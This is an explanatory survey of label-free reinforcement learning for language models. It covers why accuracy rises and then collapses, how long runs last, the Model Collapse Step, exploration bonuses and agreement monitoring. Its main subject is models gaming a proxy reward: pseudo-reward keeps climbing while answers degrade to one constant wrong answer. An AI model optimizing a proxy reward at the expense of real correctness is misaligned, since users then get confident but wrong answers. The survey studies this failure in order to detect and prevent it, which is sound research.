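# Detecting collapse and deciding when to stop label-free training of language models

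## How label-free training works and why its accuracy rises and then falls

Label-free training is a way to improve a language model by reinforcement learning without correct answers. Ordinarily, the model attempts questions with known solutions, a program compares each final answer with the solution, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. But solutions cost money and take expert time to produce, and some questions have no known solution. Label-free training replaces the comparison with a number computed from the model's own output, such as how often its attempts at a question agree or how much probability it assigned to the words it produced. Researchers also call it unsupervised reinforcement learning, self-training or, when the unlabeled questions are the test questions, test-time reinforcement learning.

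In label-free training on mathematics problems, accuracy often rises about as quickly as it does in training with real solutions. On large question sets, it later falls, sometimes to almost zero, while the reward keeps rising. Anyone who trains this way therefore has to decide when to stop without seeing the accuracy. Which measurements could help depends on what causes accuracy to rise and then fall.

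### One training step

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical loop. Each step draws 16 questions, and the model writes 32 attempts, called rollouts, at each one. A program extracts the final answer from every rollout and labels each question with its most frequent answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Rollouts that match the label earn a pseudo-reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Training then updates the model's parameters once. The next step uses new rollouts from the updated model, so the labels can change as the model does. The method relies on the majority answer being correct more often than a single attempt, so that the model can improve by learning to match it.

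The update itself is the same as in training with real solutions. In the notation of Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, it follows the average over rollouts of

A × ∇ log π(rollout | question)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the rollout and A, the advantage, states how much better than its peers the rollout did. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes the rollout's reward, subtracts the mean reward of all rollouts on that question, and divides by their standard deviation. Shafayat and colleagues used a close relative that subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts and skips the division.

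Suppose that of eight rollouts on one question, five end in the answer 12, two in 15 and one in 7. The vote share, meaning the fraction of rollouts that give the most common answer, is 5/8. Under GRPO, each rollout ending in 12 has an advantage of +0.77 and each of the other three has −1.29. The update therefore makes the first five more likely and the other three less likely, including the only two correct rollouts if the true answer is 15.

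*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that, after division by the standard deviation, a majority rollout has an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), where f is the majority answer's vote share. The advantage is 1.73 when a quarter of the rollouts agree and 0.33 when nine in ten do, so a rollout in a weak majority is reinforced more strongly than one in a strong majority. When all rollouts agree, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

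Other label-free rewards measure the model's confidence directly instead of using a vote. Self-certainty is the average distance between the model's next-token distribution and a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, so it is high when the model concentrates its probability on few tokens. The token-entropy reward is the negative of the model's average uncertainty about the next token. Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of all tokens in the rollout. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all of these rewards, including voting, cause sharpening, which means they move probability toward the answers that the model already prefers. They prove this fully for majority voting, sketch a proof for most of the confidence rewards, and give less than a sketch for self-certainty.

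### What repeated voting does to one question

Take a question whose most frequent answer has probability p. He and colleagues start from a standard objective, the expected pseudo-reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the current model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of moving. If an update reached the exact optimum, it would multiply the probability of every majority rollout by e^(1/β) and rescale the total to one:

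p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each step multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) of the top answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct. With β = 1, a top answer with probability 0.4 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93.

He et al. turn this into a convergence theorem, which assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training and that every update raises its probability, p. Under these assumptions, p converges geometrically to 1, with a stated rate of e^(−1/β), and the final model gives only the initial majority answer.

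That rate holds only for exact optimization. In the proof, each actual update covers some fraction η of the distance to the optimum, and near the end each step multiplies the gap 1 − p by 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)). With β = 1 and η = 1, this factor is 0.37, and shrinking the gap tenfold takes two to three steps. With η = 0.1, the factor is 0.94, and it takes about 35 steps. The appendix also assumes that η never drops below some positive minimum, which the theorem doesn't state. Without this assumption, p could rise at every step and still level off below 1, for example at 0.8. A single gradient step may not satisfy the assumption, because the gradient shrinks as the answers become unanimous.

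The measurements support the theorem better than this might suggest. He and colleagues trained on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. On each problem, the top answer started with 7% to 15% of the rollouts, kept its lead, and held 98.5% to 99.8% at step 50. On one problem, the gap to 100% shrank by about 12% per step, from 8.9% at step 20 to 0.2% at step 50. The approach to certainty therefore looks roughly geometric in practice, but the formula does not predict its pace.

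Another reason not to read β as a speed setting is that the recursion above penalizes distance from the current model, so its reference point moves at every step, whereas an ordinary KL penalty is based on divergence from the model that the run started with. With that fixed reference and β = 1, the question at 0.4 would stop at 0.64. The penalties used in practice are far too weak for this limit to matter. Shafayat and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.001, which makes e^(1/β) equal to e^1000, and He and colleagues used no KL term in their default runs. The learning rate and the other optimizer settings therefore determine the pace.

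Training with a confidence reward also causes sharpening. He et al. trained on each of 25 problems separately for 100 epochs, using the average log-probability of the tokens as the reward. The greedy answer, produced by always taking the most probable next token, changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training increased the model's confidence in the answer it already gave.

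### A toy set of 100 questions

Sharpening can raise accuracy without adding new knowledge. Suppose that on 60 of 100 questions, the model's most likely answer is correct and has probability 0.6. On the other 40, its most likely answer is wrong, and the correct one has probability 0.2. If the model answers each question once, its expected accuracy is (60 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.2)/100 = 44%. After full sharpening, the model always gives its most likely answer, so its accuracy is 60%.

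We can follow the path between the two by also assuming that the wrong top answer starts at probability 0.5 on each of the 40 questions and applying the exact update with β = 1.

| Updates | Accuracy of a single attempt | Mean vote share (the pseudo-reward) | Majority answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 56.0% | 60% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 77.4% | 60% |
| 2 | 56.9% | 90.3% | 60% |
| 3 | 58.8% | 96.2% | 60% |
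| Limit | 60.0% | 100% | 60% |

All of the gain comes from single attempts catching up with the vote's accuracy, which never improves. The pseudo-reward rises on both groups of questions, including the 40 where training is eliminating the remaining correct answers.

In the table, accuracy rises and then levels off without falling. It could peak and then fall if questions sharpened at different speeds. If the 60 questions sharpened completely before the other 40 changed, accuracy would reach 68% and then settle back to 60%. Sampling error could lower it a little more, because the majority answer in a small group of rollouts is sometimes not the model's most probable one. With two possible answers and the right one at 0.6, the majority of nine rollouts is wrong 27% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues,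 2026) separates this sampling error, which shrinks as the number of rollouts grows, from the error of a model whose most probable answer is wrong, which doesn't shrink. But neither uneven speeds nor sampling error brings accuracy close to zero. That would require the model to start failing questions on which the right answer was well ahead, and sharpening each question separately makes the right answer more probable on those questions.

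### Two runs that rose and fell

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, without labels on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition-style problems. They measured accuracy on three held-out sets of American competition questions. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as in a comparison run trained with true answers. It peaked around steps 400 to 600, at roughly twice the starting model's accuracy and about 75% of the final accuracy of the run with true answers. The pseudo-reward and the drift from the starting model both jumped when accuracy began to fall. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with incoherent text followed by the final answer 1. These sample outputs come from well after the peak, so they show the end state but are weaker evidence of how the decline began.

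He and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with GRPO on the same DAPO problems, using 64 questions per step and eight rollouts per question. Training on majority votes again matched or beat training on true answers at first, but later held-out accuracy fell while the pseudo-reward kept climbing. To test whether poor settings caused the decline, they varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts across five label-free rewards. Some of these choices considerably affected when accuracy fell, but nearly every configuration eventually degraded. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed around step 1,000, after roughly four passes through the data.

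Step counts from the two runs are not directly comparable. A thousand steps of 64 questions is 64,000 questions, whereas the 7B model peaked after only 6,400 to 9,600. That is about half of the DAPO set, so most questions had come up at most once when the decline began. Repeated sharpening of the same question can therefore explain little of the rise or fall in that run's accuracy, and the gains and losses had to transfer from one question to another.

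The evidence that accuracy eventually falls is strong for large, mixed question sets and weaker for other sets. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 questions of a single competition exam, accuracy held up. The next section covers how the size of a question set and the links between its questions affect how long training can run before accuracy falls.

### Why the fall needs shared parameters

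A language model has one set of parameters for all questions. An update that makes "1" more likely on one question can make it slightly more likely on others. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, work this out in a simplified model of the moment when the network writes its final answer. Each possible answer k gets a score

score of k on question x = w_k · h(x) + b_k

where h(x) is the network's internal summary of the question and its reasoning so far, and w_k and b_k are the same for every question. When k wins a vote, the update raises b_k. That raises the probability of k on all questions, which lets k win more votes, which raises b_k again. Once k wins everywhere, all rollouts agree, all advantages are zero and training stands still. A stray rollout with a different answer loses the vote and gets a negative advantage, so small deviations die out.

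The derivation shows that such an end state exists and is stable, but not that every run must reach it, because it holds the other scores fixed and assumes that any KL penalty is too weak to interfere. It fits a simpler observation by Shafayat and colleagues that a model earns the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question. A model that answers every question correctly every time earns the same reward, but giving one answer to everything is probably much easier to learn.

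Shared parameters can also spread improvements from one problem to another. He and colleagues trained a model on six problems, one at a time, where the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, and tested it on two other problems. The model went from wrong to right on both. These two were favorable picks, because training directly on each had already produced the same change, but the rise on held-out exams in the larger runs must happen in a similar way.

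It is less clear why accuracy starts to fall. One experiment suggests that the cause is labels changing during training. Shafayat and colleagues stored majority votes from the untrained model and trained against that fixed list. Training became much more stable and reached comparable accuracy, even though the stored answers had all the errors of the original model. But in an extreme test by He and colleagues, training collapsed even with fixed labels. They generated rollouts once for 1,024 questions and made 1,024 updates on them without refreshing either the rollouts or the labels. The pseudo-reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on all three held-out exams dropped to zero. Because the rollouts also became increasingly stale, the test does not isolate the effect of fixed labels, but it does show that fixing the labels is not enough to prevent collapse.

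Wrong votes also contribute to collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that replacing pseudo-labels with true ones, mostly on questions where the vote was wrong, substantially reduced collapse across several models and tasks. The most likely explanation, combining these findings, is that wrong votes introduce errors, shared parameters spread them to other questions, and new votes at every step turn them into labels.

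### Three different things called collapse

Papers use "collapse" for at least three events, and a signal that catches one can miss another.

Collapse most often means falling accuracy on held-out questions, whatever the outputs look like. He and colleagues compared five rewards, and accuracy fell with sequence probability and with both entropy-based rewards. Sequence probability drove the model toward very short responses, since every additional token lowers the product of the token probabilities, while the two entropy-based rewards led to repetitive text.

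A second usage concerns single questions. Lock-in is the point after which one answer to a question, right or wrong, holds nearly all the probability and no other answer overtakes it. The training aims for lock-in on correct answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls lock-in on a wrong answer "incorrect mode collapse", which may not show in average accuracy. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems across three models in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Accuracy fell during training on 21.6% of the problems, all of them solvable at the start, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Gains on problems that the models could already mostly solve hid the losses. He and colleagues produced a clearer case by training on 32 questions for which the starting model's majority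 vote was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, every majority answer was wrong and agreement was approaching its maximum, yet accuracy on two held-out exams had improved.

Constant-answer collapse is the end state in which the model gives one final answer to almost every question. Ye and colleagues measured it in a majority-vote run of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition mathematics. By the last 50 steps almost every rollout ended in the answer 1. Accuracy had gone from 44.0% to 2.4%, and 2.4% is also the share of questions whose true answer is 1. The mean reward had meanwhile risen from 1.354 to 1.996. (The reward included a point for a readable answer format, so its ceiling was 2.)

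A run whose model collapses to a constant answer on a varied question set also loses accuracy and locks in wrong answers. But a run can lose accuracy without collapsing to a constant answer, and it can lock in wrong answers on many questions while average accuracy stays flat or rises.

### Which quantities need labels

Researchers could plot the published rise and fall in accuracy because they had the true answers. These answers also let them identify the oracle peak, which is the checkpoint with the highest true accuracy, and compute diagnostics that cannot be computed in a label-free run. Two of these diagnostics appear throughout the literature. Label accuracy is the fraction of questions whose majority answer is correct. Reward accuracy is the fraction of rollouts whose pseudo-reward equals the reward that the true answer would have given.

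| Quantity | What it measures | Needs labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-reward | The reward in use; for majority voting its mean is the mean vote share | No |
| Flip rate | How often a question's majority answer changes from one step to the next, averaged over a window | No |
| Answer concentration | The fraction of different questions that receive the same final answer | No |
| Token entropy, answer entropy | Uncertainty about the next token; spread of the final answers to one question | No |
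| Response length | Tokens per rollout | No |
| Drift | KL divergence from the starting model | No |
| Label accuracy | Correctness of the majority answers | Yes |
| Reward accuracy | Agreement between pseudo-rewards and true rewards | Yes |
| Held-out accuracy | Correctness on questions outside the training set | Yes |

Reward accuracy can be misleading even when it is measured against true labels. In the earlier example with answers 12, 15 and 7, suppose again that 15 is correct. The majority answer is wrong, so label accuracy on that question is zero. Seven of the eight pseudo-rewards are wrong too. Only the rollout that answered 7 gets the right reward, 0, because its answer is wrong and also differs from the majority. Such accidental matches are common when wrong answers scatter widely, so reward accuracy can be fairly high even when the label is wrong.

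Sharpening lowers reward accuracy by removing the accidental matches. In the toy set, reward accuracy starts at 72%, because all rollouts on the 60 good questions get the right reward, and so do the 30% of rollouts on the other 40 that give neither the majority answer nor the correct one. At full sharpening it is 60%, the same as label accuracy, while true accuracy has risen from 44% to 60%. Reward accuracy can therefore decline moderately while a run is still improving, but a decline in label accuracy means the votes are getting worse.

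## Estimating before a run how long it can last

The simplest safeguard against collapse is a step budget, a fixed number of steps after which training stops. Published runs have lasted from under 20 steps to more than 1,500, so the budget has to be set for each run. Most of that variation comes from differences in the training questions, the optimizer settings and the starting model.

### The number of questions

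He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on random subsets of the DAPO dataset with 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 questions. Every run had 600 steps of 32 questions, so the model saw the smallest set 600 times and the largest just over once. Runs on 32 or 128 questions stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 questions held across three random seeds. No sizes between 128 and 512 were tested, so the threshold for this model could be anywhere in that range.

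The stable runs repeated their questions most, so repetition is not the problem. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behavior only on those questions, whereas a large set changes its general behavior. After 600 steps, they measured a drift from the starting model of 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512. This twofold difference is weak support for their explanation, given how sharply the outcomes differed. The drift was also measured on each run's own training questions, so it does not show how much the model's behavior changed on other questions.

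The reported 0.057 is probably an average per token, which matters to anyone who wants to use it as a threshold. The paper's formula is for whole responses, but on that scale, raising one answer's probability from 50% to nearly 100% already requires a divergence of about ln 2 = 0.69.

Test-time training usually involves few questions, and its results are mostly good. He et al. trained the same model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy rose and then held steady on those problems and on AIME 2024, a harder exam that they used only for testing. In a comparison run on all of DAPO, also with 40 questions per step, accuracy rose and then fell, as usual.

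A small training set limits how far errors spread between questions, but it doesn't make the majority votes correct. In the run described earlier on 32 questions with wrong majority votes, the model settled on wrong answers to all of them, though its accuracy on other exams improved. In test-time training, where the training questions are the ones to be answered, that run would count as a failure.

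The difficulty of the questions also seems to matter. Shafayat and colleagues trained one model with the same settings on DAPO and on 12,000 MATH problems. The DAPO run was past its peak by step 600. On MATH, accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes through the data, or after step 1,500 at 16 questions per step. DAPO is less than 1.5 times the size of this MATH set, so size alone is unlikely to explain the difference. MATH is easier, and the model's votes on it are probably right more often.

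Another comparison, by He and colleagues, is only weak evidence about the effect of dataset size. They made one pass through each of four datasets and saw a clear decline on the two largest, with 40,000 and 56,000 questions, but not on the two smaller ones. At 64 questions per step, one pass takes about 875 steps on the largest set and 125 on the smallest, so the decline on the larger sets may have occurred simply because those runs were longer.

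### Why more questions carry more risk

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the size threshold. The sharpening theorem treats each question separately, so it cannot explain why the number of questions matters. Ding's model adds one parameter that all questions share. Take N questions with two possible answers, + and −, and let the log-odds of + on question i be

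z_i = u_i + λv

Here u_i affects only question i, while v affects every question, with a strength set by λ. In a language model, v could be a preference for short answers or for the number 1. With three rollouts per question and a plain policy-gradient update, training changes the log-odds on average in proportion to

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of +. This pushes each question toward the answer it currently favors. The push is zero when the two answers are equally likely, grows until the favorite reaches a probability of 0.79, and then weakens.

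Suppose half of the questions favor + and half favor −, all equally strongly, so that their effects on v cancel. If chance then moves v slightly toward +, the questions that favor + become more certain and those that favor − become less certain. As long as the favorites are below 0.79, a more certain question has a larger effect on v, so v moves further toward +. If the favorites are already above 0.79, a more certain question has a smaller effect, and the shift dies out.

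The shared preference therefore grows only while questions are undecided, and the number of questions determines how long that lasts. Each u_i changes only when its own question comes up, so the time a question needs to become decided is proportional to N. But v changes at every step, whichever questions are in the batch, and its growth rate doesn't depend on N. By the time the questions are decided, the initial shift has grown by a factor of e^Λ, where

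Λ = λ²N ln(F*/F(a))

F* is the largest value of F, and a is the initial log-odds of each question's favorite answer.

In Ding's simulations, collapse became more likely than not once Λ passed about 2.6. With λ = 0.1 and favorites starting at 62%, the logarithm is 0.51, which gives a critical size of about 510 questions, compared with 536 in the simulations. These sizes are close to the threshold in the DAPO runs only by coincidence, since λ was a free choice. The initial favorite was correct on 80% of the questions, and accuracy stayed near that level below the critical size. Above it, accuracy fell to 50% while the pseudo-reward reached 0.999.

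The critical size varies greatly with the two quantities in the formula. Reducing λ from 0.28 to 0.035 raised the critical size from 60 questions to 5,750. When all favorites started at 80% or more, none of them changed, even with 16,384 questions. But a minority of undecided questions could still cause collapse, with a critical size of about 14,700 when 30% were undecided and 70% confident. A 16-fold increase in batch size only about doubled the critical size. Adam, an optimizer commonly used for language models, raised it about ninefold in one comparison.

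The equations also imply that if a set is far above the critical size, v takes over before individual questions have sharpened much. The time this takes depends on the growth rate of v, which is the same for any N, so a set of 50,000 questions should last about as many steps as one of 5,000. The DAPO runs are loosely consistent with this, since every set from 512 to 16,384 questions collapsed within 600 steps.

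### Forecasts from the starting network

A real network has many shared parameters, and some of them help protect against collapse. Sharpening the model's answer to one question can also sharpen its answers to others toward those it already favors, which shortens the undecided period. Ding uses the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a training step on one question changes the model's answer score on another. One average over this table measures the tendency to push all questions toward the same answer, and a second measures the protective tendency to push each question toward its own favored answer. If the protective tendency is strong enough, the theory predicts no collapse for any number of questions.

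Both averages are available before training starts, so they could in principle be used to forecast how long a run can last. Ding tested this in 924 runs with small Transformers that had to decide whether the sum of three digits exceeded the sum of three others. The networks first trained briefly with labels, reaching 82% to 92% accuracy, and then continued training without them.

These runs support the mechanism well. One version of the network processed the digits in both orders and subtracted the results, which cancels any preference shared by all questions. It never collapsed in 168 runs. When Ding added back a shared preference at least roughly as strong as a question's effect on itself, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. One ordinary network collapsed in none of six runs with 16 questions and in all six with 512 or more.

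The forecasts were less successful. They came from simulations that used the starting network's measured couplings and initial answers. When a run that collapsed was paired with one that did not, the collapsed run had the higher predicted risk 87% of the time. But the average predicted risk was 46%, whereas 71% of runs collapsed. Ding also compared the forecast with the majority outcome for each combination of network and set size. The two agreed for 71% of combinations, while always predicting collapse would have been right for 73%.

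Much of the forecasts' ability to rank networks came from identifying those with no shared preference, which is little help to someone who has already chosen an ordinary language model. Among ordinary networks, the forecasts were correct in 67% of cases, whereas always predicting collapse would have been correct in 81%. One confident network had a predicted amplification of 0.000 but still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Some of the errors arise because the couplings change during training. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in the first pass through the data. But the couplings of the ordinary networks changed much less, so the forecast errors for those networks must have another cause.

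Ding did not test a pretrained language model, and computing the kernel for one would take a lot of compute. A less demanding check is to sample rollouts from the starting model and count the questions for which no answer is clearly the most common. According to the theory, the risk of collapse comes from these questions, but there is not enough evidence to estimate from the count how many steps a run can last.

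### Settings that change the pace

In their tuning experiments on DAPO, He and colleagues changed one setting at a time. The majority-vote runs started from defaults of 64 questions per step, eight rollouts, a temperature of 1.0 and no KL penalty. "Stable" in the table means only that the run lasted for one pass through the data, about 270 steps.

| Setting | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per question | 4 or 8 | Stable for one pass |
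| | 16 | Collapse within 220 steps |
| | 32 | Collapse within 180 steps |
| Questions per update (mini-batch) | 1 | Collapse within 20 steps |
| | 16 or 32 | In between |
| | 64 | Most stable |
| KL penalty | 0.005 | Collapse about 40 steps later, with more variable training |
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 or 0.8 | Faster sharpening and unstable label accuracy |
| | 1.2 | Stable for longer, but with a lower peak |

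The number of updates could explain most of the difference in how many steps the mini-batch runs lasted. With a mini-batch of 1, the 64 questions in each step produce 64 separate updates, so 20 steps contain 1,280 updates. The most stable configuration made one update per step and collapsed around step 1,000, so the two runs lasted for a similar number of updates. He and colleagues attribute the difference to stale rewards, because later updates within a step use rollouts from an older version of the model. Staleness may also contribute, but a budget should specify updates as well as steps.

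The effect of rollouts is surprising, since a larger group gives a more reliable vote. He and colleagues argue that more rollouts strengthen the majority signal, but their formula for the size of an exact update does not include the number of rollouts. Another possible reason is that GRPO skips questions on which all rollouts agree. If the model gives its top answer 95% of the time, eight rollouts are unanimous 66% of the time and 32 rollouts only 19% of the time. With 32 rollouts, training therefore keeps updating the model on questions that it would mostly skip with eight.

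Ding's simulations suggest the opposite. Going from three to 16 rollouts raised the critical number of questions from 548 to 1,557. But Ding, unlike He and colleagues, adjusted the step size so that learning was similarly fast for each group size. Training with a larger group may be safer at the same learning speed but still collapse sooner at the same learning rate.

Not all of these results hold for other rewards. With self-certainty, mini-batch size and the number of rollouts made little difference, but accuracy also improved less. Training with either of the two entropy rewards or with sequence probability lasted considerably longer at temperature 1.2, whereas self-certainty did better at 1.0.

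### The starting model

How long a run lasts varies as much between models as between settings. In majority-vote training on DAPO, He et al. found that Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. The reward accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B was close to zero by step 200, while that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model of the same size and family, stayed above 80% throughout. The DeepSeek model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model. Fine-tuning also delayed the collapse of Llama models but did not prevent it.

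Larger models do not always last longer. Qwen3-1.7B remained stable for much longer than Qwen3-4B, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama derivative outlasted its 8-billion-parameter version by about 40 steps. However, Ye and colleagues found that the larger Qwen3-14B-Base avoided the immediate collapse they had seen with majority voting, although it still declined late in training. The safest assumption is that a step count from one model is weak evidence of how long another will last, even within the same family.

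He and colleagues also report that base models started with higher token entropy than their fine-tuned versions and collapsed sooner, as Ding's theory would predict. The vote shares are harder to reconcile with the theory. The most stable Qwen models kept a mean vote share between 0.3 and 0.6 for the whole run, so their answers to many questions stayed split without the models collapsing. Weak shared coupling might explain this, but nobody measured the coupling.

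### The Model Collapse Step

If models differ this much, one option is to train each candidate in a short pilot run until it collapses and record when that happens. He and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% under majority-vote training. They propose using it to choose a base model for ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. Their theory is that a model whose confidence tracks correctness will last longer in label-free training and also learn more when trained with labels.

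The experiment covered seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. Training used a mini-batch of 1 with eight rollouts to speed up collapse, and the models collapsed after 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer generally gained more on AIME 2024 from one pass of training with true answers. The number of steps before collapse correlated with this gain at least as well as a common alternative, the difference between a model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts and its chance in one. But the seven values form two clusters, three between 14 and 22 and four between 112 and 195. A strong correlation could come mostly from telling the clusters apart, which is easier than ranking similar models.

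The seven pilot runs needed about 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for seven full training runs, a 5.6-fold saving. Most of the saving comes from the weak models. At the 32 questions per step assumed here, a model that collapses at step 14 has used 448 of the 17,000 questions, a 38-fold saving, while one that collapses at step 195 has used 6,240, a 2.7-fold saving. With the default 64 questions per step, all these savings would be half as large.

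The training needs no correct answers, but measuring the indicator requires them, although He and colleagues state otherwise. Reward accuracy is computed from the true answers, so nobody can check the 1% threshold without labels. A small labeled sample would be enough to estimate reward accuracy, but anyone who has one can also measure the model's accuracy directly and stop near the peak.

The 1% threshold may also miss a complete collapse. Once a model gives the same answer to every question, its reward accuracy equals the share of questions for which that answer is correct. In the MATH run described earlier, which ended with the model answering 1 to almost every question, that share was 2.4%. Because this is above 1%, the run might never have reached its Model Collapse Step, even though the model had completely collapsed.

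A label-free substitute would have to recognize the same end state. Vote share alone won't do, because it also approaches 100% when training succeeds on a small set. Answer concentration is more informative. Let c be the fraction of questions whose majority answer is the same, and q the fraction for which that answer is actually correct. The accuracy of the majority answers can then be at most

1 − c + q

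If 99% of questions receive the answer 1 and that answer is correct for 2.4% of questions, at most 3.4% of the majority answers are right. Without labels, the share of questions for which the common answer is correct, q, has to be guessed. It is usually small on varied problems with numerical answers, but it would be around 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, making the bound much weaker. A sensible pilot measure would be the first step at which vote share and answer concentration are both close to 100%. This measure would miss a model that collapses onto several wrong answers, and He et al. did not test whether it ranks models in the same way as their own.

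Even a perfect substitute would set the step budget too high, because it marks the end of the collapse. In the DAPO run by Shafayat and colleagues, accuracy peaked around steps 400 to 600, and after step 1,200 the model was giving a constant answer. Training until the collapse step would have kept the worst checkpoint. When He and colleagues varied the mini-batch size and the number of rollouts, the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable but the step counts changed, and they give no formula for converting step counts between settings. The Model Collapse Step can therefore help choose between models, but setting a budget for the chosen model requires a pilot at the real settings, and the budget should be well below the collapse step found in that pilot.

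### Three regimes for exploration bonuses

Another way to lengthen a run is to reward the model for continuing to give several different answers to a question. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how strong this reward has to be to prevent collapse. They analyze one question at a time, so "collapse" here means that the model settles on a single answer to that question, right or wrong.

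In the simplest case, the reward for an answer is the probability that another rollout agrees with it, and an additional term of strength c pulls the model toward giving all n answers equal probability. If the top answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally, the two effects balance when

c = M(1 − M) × n/(n − 1)

With ten possible answers, this gives a c that is 0.10 when all answers are equally likely, rises to 0.278 when the top answer has half the probability, and falls again beyond that. If c is below 0.10, one answer always takes the lead and keeps most of the probability. If c is above 0.278, the model returns to equal probabilities from any starting point. In between, the outcome depends on where the model starts. At c = 0.2, a top answer that starts below 23.5% loses its lead, while one that starts above that rises to 76.5% and stays there.

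This is why preventing lock-in takes a weaker exploration term than undoing it. At the start, the top answer has a small lead and the agreement reward favors it only weakly. To undo lock-in, the exploration term has to bring the top answer's share back down through 50%, where the strength needed is greatest.

Pulling the model toward equal probabilities is not a useful goal in itself, since the model then has no preferred answer. Hwang and Hwang also study a bonus for rare answers, which adds −b·ln(s) to a rollout's reward, where s is the fraction of rollouts that gave the same answer. Consider a nearly locked-in question, with G rollouts of which all but one agree. The odd one out gets b·ln(G) from the bonus, while each of the others gets 1 for agreement and b·ln(G/(G − 1)) from the bonus. The odd answer has the higher reward if

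b > 1/ln(G − 1)

which is 0.51 for eight rollouts. Almost the same strength is needed to prevent lock-in and to undo it, so the middle regime disappears.

It returns if the bonus is added after GRPO has divided the rewards by their standard deviation. In a nearly unanimous group of eight, this division triples the advantage of agreeing but leaves the bonus unchanged. Undoing lock-in then requires b = 1.55, and preventing it requires about 1.38. With 64 rollouts, undoing it requires 1.95 and preventing it 0.57. A bonus strength copied from another project could easily be off by a factor of three if the bonus enters the calculation at a different point there.

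Experiments supported the thresholds. Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH problems with eight rollouts each. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the initially undecided questions had locked in by step 200. A bonus of 0.6 applied before the division reduced this to at most 2% in all six runs, while the same bonus applied after the division left it at 62% to 77%. In runs at other strengths, the threshold fell between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it. None of these runs started from a locked-in model, but in a separate test with multiple-choice questions, a locked-in model stayed locked in at bonus strengths that had kept an undecided model from locking in.

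The bonus of 0.6 removed most of the improvement in accuracy. A single attempt was correct 35.4% of the time in the untrained model, 48.1% after training without a bonus, and 36.5% after training with it. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was 71.0% with the bonus and 56.1% without it, which is valuable if something else can pick out the correct attempt. But the gain in single-attempt accuracy comes from lock-in on correct answers, which the bonus also prevents.

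Ding instead tried a bonus aimed at constant-answer collapse. It rewards varied answers across questions while still allowing the model to become certain about each one. In one small Transformer, seven of eight runs without the bonus ended in a constant answer, compared with none of 24 at a bonus strength of 0.5 or more. Accuracy still fell to chance because the network had learned a different rule, unrelated to the task. That rule gave both answers about equally often, so answer concentration would have looked normal.

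## Monitoring agreement between sampled answers

A step budget set in advance is a rough guess, so it helps to monitor the run as well. Monitoring the final answers takes the least extra compute, because majority-vote training already samples a group of them for every question. Four statistics describe how well the answers agree: vote share and answer entropy within one question, flip rate over time, and answer concentration across questions.

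### The four statistics on a small example

Vote share depends only on how many rollouts give a question's most frequent answer. Answer entropy also depends on how the remaining rollouts are spread. If a fraction s_k of the rollouts gives answer k, the entropy is

H = −Σ s_k ln s_k

This is 0 when all rollouts agree and ln 8 = 2.08 when eight rollouts give eight different answers.

Lin and colleagues compute a question's flip rate over a window of W steps:

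flip rate at step t = (number of changes in the majority answer during the last W steps) / W

They use W = 5, which requires six consecutive majority answers. They also use a simpler version for a whole batch, which is the fraction of questions whose majority answer has just changed.

Answer concentration is the fraction of questions that share the most common majority answer.

| Question | Eight final answers | Vote share | Answer entropy | Last six majority answers | Flip rate |
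|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 (five times), 15 (twice), 7 | 0.625 | 0.90 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 0.0 |
| B | 1 (eight times) | 1.000 | 0.00 | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 (four times), 3 (three times), 8 | 0.500 | 0.97 | 3, 3, 1, 1, 3, 1 | 0.6 |
| D | 40 (four times), 2, 5, 16, 90 | 0.500 | 1.39 | 40, 25, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0.4 |

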